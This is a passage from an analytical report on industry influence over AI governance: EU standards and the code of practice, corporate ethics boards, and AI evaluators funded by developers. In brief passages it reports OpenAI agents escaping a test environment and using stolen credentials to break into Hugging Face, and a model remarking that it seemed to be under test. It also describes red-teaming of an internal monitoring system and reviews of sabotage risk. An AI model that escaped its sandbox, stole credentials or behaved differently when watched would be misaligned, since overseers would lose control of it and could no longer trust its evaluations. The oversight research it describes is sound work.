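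The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how. The decision does not require the bodies to publish minutes or name members' employers.

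### The dispute over ISO 42001

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also JTC 21's editor for the European one.

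The international text treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. The same expert said that under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profit. Nobody on the international committee had objected to the definition until JTC 21 members read it alongside the Act.

JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission separately ruled the international standard unsuitable. Judged by its result, the push was an attempt at influence rather than capture, because it failed, but it still delayed the work by more than a year. The European replacement, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC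 standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

### Late standards and later deadlines

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard with legal force so far. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the other standards are still in development. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators gave the missing standards as one of the reasons for the delay.

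Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately delaying JTC 21 to keep the work in the international bodies. They offered no direct evidence, and the motive was doubtful at the time, because the Act's requirements were going to apply on schedule whether or not the standards existed. Late standards would have left companies with obligations and no easy way to prove they had met them. With the Omnibus, companies have seen late standards lead to a delay in the law, which gives anyone who dislikes the law a reason to be slow in committee.

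The Omnibus had other causes too. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*, which also carries company responses, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, attribute it largely to lobbying by technology companies. If the groups are right, the companies achieved more by influencing the legislature than by influencing the committee, because they lost the dispute over ISO 42001 but gained a 16-month delay.

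Rushing standards carries its own risks. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts to go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the public comment stage, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Skipping the final vote denies national delegations full of company staff a chance to block a strict text, but it also removes the last check on changes that a few drafters make after the comments come in.

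### Writing the code of practice

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, separately. The Commission has not yet requested standards for them. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, which it presents as comparable to standards, although the code gives no presumption of conformity. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories were promised a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

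In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. They ran four working groups with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and a final text in July 2025, more than two months late.

In principle, this design fixes two of JTC 21's weaknesses, because the drafters worked for no model developer and anyone in the working groups could read and comment on each draft. But developers also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that this gave technology companies "structural advantages" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). In their report, *Coded for Privileged Access* (Corporate Europe Observatory), the two groups accuse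 the companies of using those advantages to weaken the text.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the work. The European Writers' Council, which took part on behalf of authors and is in dispute with developers over copyright, called the procedures flawed and favourable to industry. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the two campaign groups also complained to the Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

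Nobody disputes that the workshops took place. Whether they changed the code is harder to establish, but the published drafts allow a partial test.

### One provision through the drafts

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists risks that every signatory has to assess. Campaigners fought hardest to keep large-scale discrimination on that list.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Large-scale discrimination |
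|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Required |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | Moved to a list of risks that signatories could consider |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Off the required list, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they search for further risks |

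The change between the first and third drafts fits the campaigners' account. Developers wanted fewer obligations, they had private access to the drafters, and an obligation became optional.

Two other explanations also fit. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants just as easily, so a lawyer with no stake in the outcome could have recommended the same cut. The remaining risks are also the ones the catastrophic-risk safety movement cares most about, so someone from a present-harms group could suspect the experts' priorities as readily as Google's. Britain's institute had dropped bias from its remit a month before the third draft appeared, without any developer workshops.

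The code's list of risks kept some that developers would probably not have chosen. It kept manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its own safety framework in April 2025. It also kept loss of control, which Meta's framework did not cover, although it covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The late access that Nemitz and Oueslati describe did not shorten the list. Between the third draft and the final text, this provision moved slightly towards the campaigners' position, though other provisions may have moved the other way.

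The developers' privileged access is well documented. It may have affected this provision, but this is unproven. The workshops were still a mistake because outsiders could not see the developers' arguments and reply to them. Publishing a summary of each workshop before the next draft would have solved most of the problem with little extra work.

### Complaints that the code was too strict

Companies and the American government were attacking the code at the same time. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". By the end of April 2025 the US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Meta refused to sign the final text. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

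Complaints from both sides do not show that a text is balanced, because each side gains by complaining while the drafters can still change it. Meta's refusal to sign is better evidence, since it came after the drafting ended and meant giving up the easier treatment that signatories get. It suggests that Meta, at least, had not captured the code. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. They may have found the final text mild, or may have judged that even a demanding code was safer than arguing with the regulator on their own.

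The list of required risks did not shrink after the American letter arrived. Combined pressure from large companies and a government was still dangerous, because the government could threaten Europe with trade measures that no civil-society group could offset.

### Who interprets the code

The 13 experts finished their work in July 2025, and the Commission's AI Office now decides in practice what the code requires. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including with fines. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, which have final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

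Interpretation can change a code as much as drafting can. Commitment 8, for example, requires developers to say who is responsible for managing systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the European Commission's digital department published in October, discusses how to interpret this commitment. It draws on the text's wording and purpose and on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist for developers. A developer that completes the checklist will probably expect the AI Office to be satisfied. Whoever writes such documents therefore has some of the power that the 13 experts had, but far fewer people read the drafts.

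The AI Office also deals with companies one at a time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. The answers the office accepts will become internal precedents, whether or not outsiders learn of them. Competing interests are still balanced mainly in an Advisory Forum, whose members that month elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company. The forum can advise the office but cannot overrule it.

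### What a seat achieves

Balanced membership helped JTC 21 find a flaw in the international definition of risk. A committee dominated by industry had missed or tolerated the flaw, but members who read the definition with the law in mind noticed it. Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded organisations, convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)). This shows that ANEC attended, but outsiders cannot tell which clauses it changed, because the working drafts and comments are confidential.

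The Commission was also a powerful ally to the objectors because it could refuse to cite a standard, and everyone in the room knew it. Without that power, a consumer expert with no vote would have had little to bargain with against delegations that could vote. The Commission had also removed a conflict of interest it had created. It had relied on the consultancy EY to assess drafts of earlier standards, but EY also has staff on JTC 21, so the Commission uses its own officials for AI standards. About a dozen of them reviewed every draft in February 2025 and sent back a list of problems.

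The code had about 1,000 participants, a broader membership than JTC 21, but discrimination still came off the required list. A participant with ten minutes to comment on a long draft has less influence than a company with a policy team and an afternoon with the chairs. Paying a few people from consumer groups, unions and universities to work on a text full time would probably help more than inviting another 500 volunteers. They would also need a vote, or at least a published reply to each objection. Consultants should have to name their clients.

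Some academics would go further and propose a "twin track", in which the existing bodies keep the standards that make products work together or set basic safety levels, while the Commission presides over the drafting of standards for digital laws (*European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, from the University of Birmingham). This would weaken companies' influence over the drafting. It would also give control of the drafting to the Commission, which held the separate workshops and received Washington's letter, and it would remove the division of labour that helped in the dispute over ISO 42001, where one body wrote the text and another could reject it.

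## Case histories: ethics boards appointed by companies and governments

The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice could at least produce a text that companies had a reason to sign. Ethics boards usually have less leverage. A company or government picks respected outsiders, asks for their advice and remains free to ignore it.

An ethics board can fail because its members change their advice to suit an interested party, or because the institution ignores their honest advice or shuts the board down. Only the first failure is capture, because an ignored board has not changed its findings. The two failures also need different remedies, since rules about who selects and dismisses members protect a board from pressure but don't make the institution consider its advice.

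Four well-documented boards show both problems. Google announced an AI council in 2019 and closed it nine days later. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lost most of its AI ethics board in 2022. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group wrote ethics guidelines in 2018 and 2019. Meta's Oversight Board has ruled on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts since January 2021.

| | Who chose the members | Who controlled the money | Who supplied the information | Who could end it |
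|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Axon's board | Axon | Axon | Axon | Axon |
| EU expert group | A Commission department | The Commission, which paid travel costs but no fees | Members, public consultation and Commission studies | The Commission |
| Meta's Oversight Board | At first Meta and the co-chairs, now the board and trustees | Trustees, with money from Meta | Mostly Meta | Nobody at once, but Meta can stop adding money |

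These four cases are famous partly because people resigned or complained in public. A board that quietly told its company what it wanted to hear would not have drawn that attention, so the cases cannot show how often boards fail or which kind of failure is more common. Meta's board is the only one with a trust and the only one still working, but this doesn't show that a trust keeps a board going, because Meta's board also has far more money than the others and judges individual posts rather than whole products.

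### Red lines in the EU guidelines

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* advertised for a group of up to 30, but the Commission appointed 52. According to slides that Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, showed at the European Parliament, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 26 from industry, including lobbying associations, and only four experts in ethics. The group was to decide by consensus or, failing that, by simple majority. If industry held 26 of the 52 seats, its members could block any motion by voting together.

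Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. The terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" were both cut from the final text, which refers to "critical concerns" instead.

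Metzinger told EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, had instructed him to remove "non-negotiable". He said industry members had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving". Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this.

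The Commission and other members have defended the group's membership. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, said that the group's work went well beyond ethics and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. Bonefeld-Dahl called it "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group". The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the policy researcher Andrea Renda, whose posts or research received Google funding, told EUobserver that funders had not influenced them. These replies address the charge that industry had too many seats, but not that it threatened to walk out.

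If Metzinger's account is right, this is closer to capture than anything known about the code of practice, because an interested party got the text changed with a threat rather than evidence. But industry was not the only side to use the tactic. Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, such as AI that escapes human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw unless it was removed, and it shrank to a footnote. In a body that wants consensus, anyone whose departure would embarrass the organisers has something like a veto.

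Metzinger wrote that he was not proud of the compromise but thought it the best text in the world on the subject (extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*). His slides define ethics washing as cultivating ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The EU did not avoid or replace regulation in this case, and any delay was short. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the version legislators passed in 2024 bans some kinds of social scoring, one of the uses on the deleted list.

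The Commission also ignored some of the group's advice. EUobserver reports that the Commission used only five of the group's seven principles in the 2021 proposal and dismissed the other two as too vague for a law. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the group had already complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

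### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its external AI advisory council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) named eight members, who would meet four times that year to consider questions such as facial recognition. A public report would summarise their discussions.

Two appointments to Google's AI ethics council drew objections. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and thousands of Google employees had recently protested against Google's work on drone imaging for the US Air Force. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had argued against legal protections for gay and transgender people. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reports that 855 employees and 143 other people had signed a protest letter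 by 1 April. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, had by then withdrawn, saying the council was not the right forum for his work. On 4 April Google closed the council before its first meeting, adding a note to its announcement that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment".

The council never issued a finding, so only its membership could be captured, and the pressure on that came from both political sides. The objections to James came from the left. Google had also been facing complaints of political bias from the right, and MIT Technology Review suggests that the company may have picked James and Gibbens to appease those critics. Its evidence is circumstantial. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, and Trump tweeted afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness". James later complained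 in The Washington Post about the hostility she had met, but there is little sign that conservatives attacked the council itself.

The employees wanted people from vulnerable groups on the council, not a softer line on Google, so this was not a simple case of industry capture. Google had not published its reasons for choosing each member. If it had, it could have defended James or replaced her. Instead, closing the whole council was the easiest option, and nobody had the power to stop it.

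### Axon's Taser drones

Axon's board was more successful at first. Over about four years it persuaded the company to keep facial recognition off its body cameras and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Members also learned what products Axon was considering, which let them warn legislators and the public. The board's advice was never binding, and Axon sometimes rejected it.

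In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. A few weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to be stationed in schools and other public places, with constant camera surveillance. The announcement came days after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never considered this use of the drones. Nine of its 12 members resigned on 6 June, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

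Only eight people had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned must have supported it. Axon had overruled the majority, but members on both sides of the vote agreed that it had broken its commitment to consult them.

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said he had gone public because the idea belonged in the debate about school safety (MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022)). He also regretted that members had left before the company could answer their technical questions. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, replied that Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product, so it had time to ask (both in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Friedman's point is hard to answer, because a company that wants a public debate can still hear from its advisers first.

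This board did not bend. It gave its advice, and the company went round it.

### Meta's irrevocable trust

Meta, then called Facebook, tried to fund its Oversight Board with money it could not withdraw. In October 2019 it set up a trust under a Delaware law that allows a trust to serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The trust owns a company that employs the staff and holds the members' contracts. Meta has put in $280 million, $130 million at the start and $150 million later, and cannot take it back. It may swap the trust's assets for others, but the trustees decide whether the replacements are worth as much.

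The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) also make members hard to remove, requiring a breach of the code of conduct, a two-thirds vote of the other members, and the consent of the trustees. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reports that people consulted about the plan worried that Facebook would hold the power to remove members. The charter gave that power to the trust and barred the trustees from removing members over content decisions.

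The Oversight Board's independence from Meta has several gaps. Meta appoints the trustees and reads the trust's annual reports before deciding on future funding. Under the trust deed published by the Oversight Board (2026), nobody has to contribute more, apart from an exception in the section on liability. Changes to the deed or the charter need Meta's consent. Meta also supplies most of what the board knows about a case. It must hand over the post, its history and the reason for Meta's decision, but the bylaws say only that it "may" provide other information the board requests, such as how many people the post reached.

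Irrevocable money protects a board for as long as the money lasts. If a company pays for three years at a time, members who offend it in the first year are safe for two more years, but in the last year it can punish them within months by declining to renew. If the company instead paid each year for the year three years ahead, a loss of funding would always be equally far off. Compulsory pooled fees would protect the board more, because no single company would decide on renewal.

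### The Oversight Board since 2025

Meta also builds AI models, so its board's recent history is relevant to other developers. In April 2025 the board sharply criticised Meta for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on topics such as immigration. In May 2026 Meta agreed to fund the board through 2028 (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). The sum is secret, and only part of the money for 2028 had been transferred. On 20 October 2026 the board's co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections in Brazil and elsewhere and of an Instagram account for "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

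A board that criticises its funder this openly has probably not been captured by it. But at the time of each rebuke, Meta had already promised funding for at least another year, so neither rebuke shows how members behave when a renewal is due.

The more obvious problem is that Meta can reject the board's policy recommendations, though it must respond to them. It must obey the board's rulings on individual posts, of which there have been more than 200, but policy affects far more people than any one post.

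The board would also like to advise AI companies. Tolomia reports that Meta has not moved forward with the idea, which would require changes to the board's legal documents. Meta can fairly say that it paid for a board to judge its own platforms, but the board cannot reduce its dependence on Meta by finding other clients unless Meta agrees.

Unlike Meta's trust, Anthropic's has trustees who elect some of the company's directors and do not publish findings on disputed questions. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of its shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, whereas Meta cannot rewrite its trust alone. Developers have turned to outside evaluators for judgements on particular models, and they invite or hire these evaluators themselves, as Kalkar and colleagues describe.

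### What resignation achieves

The board's 8 to 4 vote had not stopped the drone project, but Axon paused it as the board resigned. By April 2023 Axon was again writing about robots that could carry "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought a Belgian maker of military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon had not sold any Taser drones by then, and said it was still exploring the concept.

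The resignations also deprived the public of a source of information about the company. Axon replaced the board it had ignored with a council that would be easier to influence. One of Axon's executive vice presidents led the council, which advised on a limited number of products a year. The Markup found no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

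The nine continued to speak publicly after resigning. In January 2023 former members published a report recommending safety thresholds for armed drones, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any use of force. Ryan Calo, one of those who resigned, told The Markup that ethics matters but "law needs to be a backstop".

Resignation is therefore a weak safeguard, though it can usefully alert the public. It draws attention once, and only if the members are well known, leave together and can say why. Threats to resign can also serve the people a board is supposed to judge, as they did in the EU group. Axon's board members would have been helped more by a rule requiring the company to wait, say, 90 days after receiving their advice, and to publish a reply, before announcing anything they had not reviewed. Keeping the board's reports on a website that Axon did not control would have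 cost almost nothing.

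## Case histories: evaluators and auditors paid by AI companies

A company can privately ignore an ethics board's opinions, but an outside evaluator's test results are harder to ignore once customers and regulators have read them. The terms of the evaluator's work therefore matter, and developers set most of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually share non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

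### Access, time, money and publication

Two of the best-known evaluators are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive people. METR became independent in 2023. It began as a team inside the nonprofit that Paul Christiano ran before he joined the American testing institute. Neither METR nor Apollo can make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

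The developer also sets the timetable. In February 2026, after a short test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without many more experiments. It gave no verdict, and Anthropic released the model.

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers all outside assessors payment or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. METR takes no fees from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. On its *Updates* page, METR reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026.

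An auditor that refuses fees avoids being paid by the company it judges, but it still depends on that company for access. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model, and that access probably matters more to METR than any fee. Donors may have fixed views too. Open Philanthropy funded Christiano's nonprofit while METR's team belonged to it, and Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Readers should know about such ties just as they should know about a company's fee. But METR has since criticised Anthropic bluntly, which makes it less likely that the ties softened its findings.

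Publication often needs the developer's consent as well. METR disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. Apollo's recommendation that Anthropic not release an early version of Claude Opus 4 became public through Anthropic's own system card. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before release, and it deserves credit for publishing advice it could have left out.

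### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released a benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its several hundred difficult problems, which Epoch kept secret so developers could not train models on the answers. The best models solved under 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

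Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the LessWrong forum that most of the mathematicians had not known about this support. Some said they might not have contributed if they had known. It then emerged that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of the questions and solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check for such training. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running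 its own test.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have allowed more computing time, and Epoch used a different selection of problems. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, from a run with less computing, that was close to Epoch's result.

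Epoch published a result that embarrassed its funder within months, so there is little sign that the money influenced its findings. But the secrecy did harm, because for weeks people judged a headline score without knowing that the company reporting it had paid for the test and held most of the answers. The secrecy also denied contributors the chance to refuse. Experiments suggest that readers often discount conflicted advice too little even when the conflict is disclosed, but disclosure could still have helped mathematicians decide whether to contribute, which is a simpler choice than how much to believe a score.

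The verbal promise not to train on the problems was the weakest part of the arrangement. An evaluator can check such a promise by comparing a model's scores on problems the developer has seen with its scores on equally hard problems the developer hasn't seen. With 50 problems in each set, scores of about 25% on the seen problems and 10% on the unseen ones would suggest the developer had trained on the problems, but the gap could still be due to chance. The held-back set therefore has to be large, which makes it expensive.

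### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, after this and other incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees. Evaluators would see evidence that tests of a finished model could not reveal, such as how staff use unreleased systems.

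Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 18 September, with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, added METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and reported early talks with Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

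Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial standard. Its operational independence is less clear, because its team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied a similar problem in twelve African evaluation projects and in joint tests by government institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, data or model access it relied on were at most partially independent. METR has far more money than most of those projects and could stop working with Anthropic without closing. But Anthropic keeps the stronger position because METR would lose access to the evidence.

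Accenture raises a different concern because part of its business earns money when customers adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, which another part evaluates. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 staff on Claude. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, as American law restricts what financial auditors may sell to their clients. That rule would not cover Accenture's work for Claude's customers, but a ban on evaluating any product the evaluator helps to sell would cover it.

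Sharing an office may also change how evaluators think. Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, already see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of leading developers. Six people who eat lunch with the researchers they assess will understand the work better and probably come to like the researchers. Replacing the team every year or two would limit how much they like the researchers, but also how well they understand the work.

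### What METR could publish

The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have changed. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. METR considered this a large step towards proper scrutiny, but said its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

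The next year METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. This criticism suggests that METR was not captured.

On 20 October 2026 METR published a shorter review of another part of Anthropic's reporting. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but kept every conclusion. But the review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, so it contained little that Anthropic had reason to hide.

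Two weeks later METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic had no veto but could redact any nonpublic information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, say whether they depended on redacted material, and publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

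As METR looked deeper, the public saw less of its evidence. This is partly unavoidable, since an evaluator limited to publishable material would see little. But readers must now trust METR where they once had to trust Anthropic, and they can't tell whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence well. METR itself wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The access still gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up that was less than a doubling. In the version METR read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less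 than two".

The public statement was accurate but more reassuring than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication of that disagreement. The loss of its veto was therefore an improvement, even with heavy redactions.

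A neutral third party could decide disputed redactions. Reuters had already described a fight over publication in mid-October, according to Kalkar and colleagues. They would give an arbitrator the final say over access to information, and extending that role to redactions would be a small step. The arbitrator would need some kind of security clearance and would have to be appointed neutrally.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

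Evaluators also learn from a developer's staff, who know which questions to ask. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports, including Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), suggested that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

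On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leaders and safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests (both in Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

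OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what they had shared or which rule they had broken.

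Both accounts could be largely true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send the evaluator a document that company rules protect, and a company can punish a genuine breach more harshly when the result embarrassed it. The messages and the wording of the policy would settle much of the dispute. OpenAI has both and may have legal reasons not to publish them, but until it does, outsiders have only the accusation and the denial to go on.

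Nothing suggests that the dismissals changed METR's findings. The Hugging Face report was already out, and OpenAI had evidently not cut METR off. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

The effect on OpenAI's remaining staff is a greater worry. An employee who has seen three colleagues leave may be afraid to volunteer anything beyond answers to an evaluator's questions, and METR would not know what it had missed. This would be information capture, whether or not OpenAI intended it. Developers could reduce this fear by writing a list of what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. An evaluator could also ask for the right to interview staff without a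 manager present and to report any refusal.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

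The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each one agreed to do:

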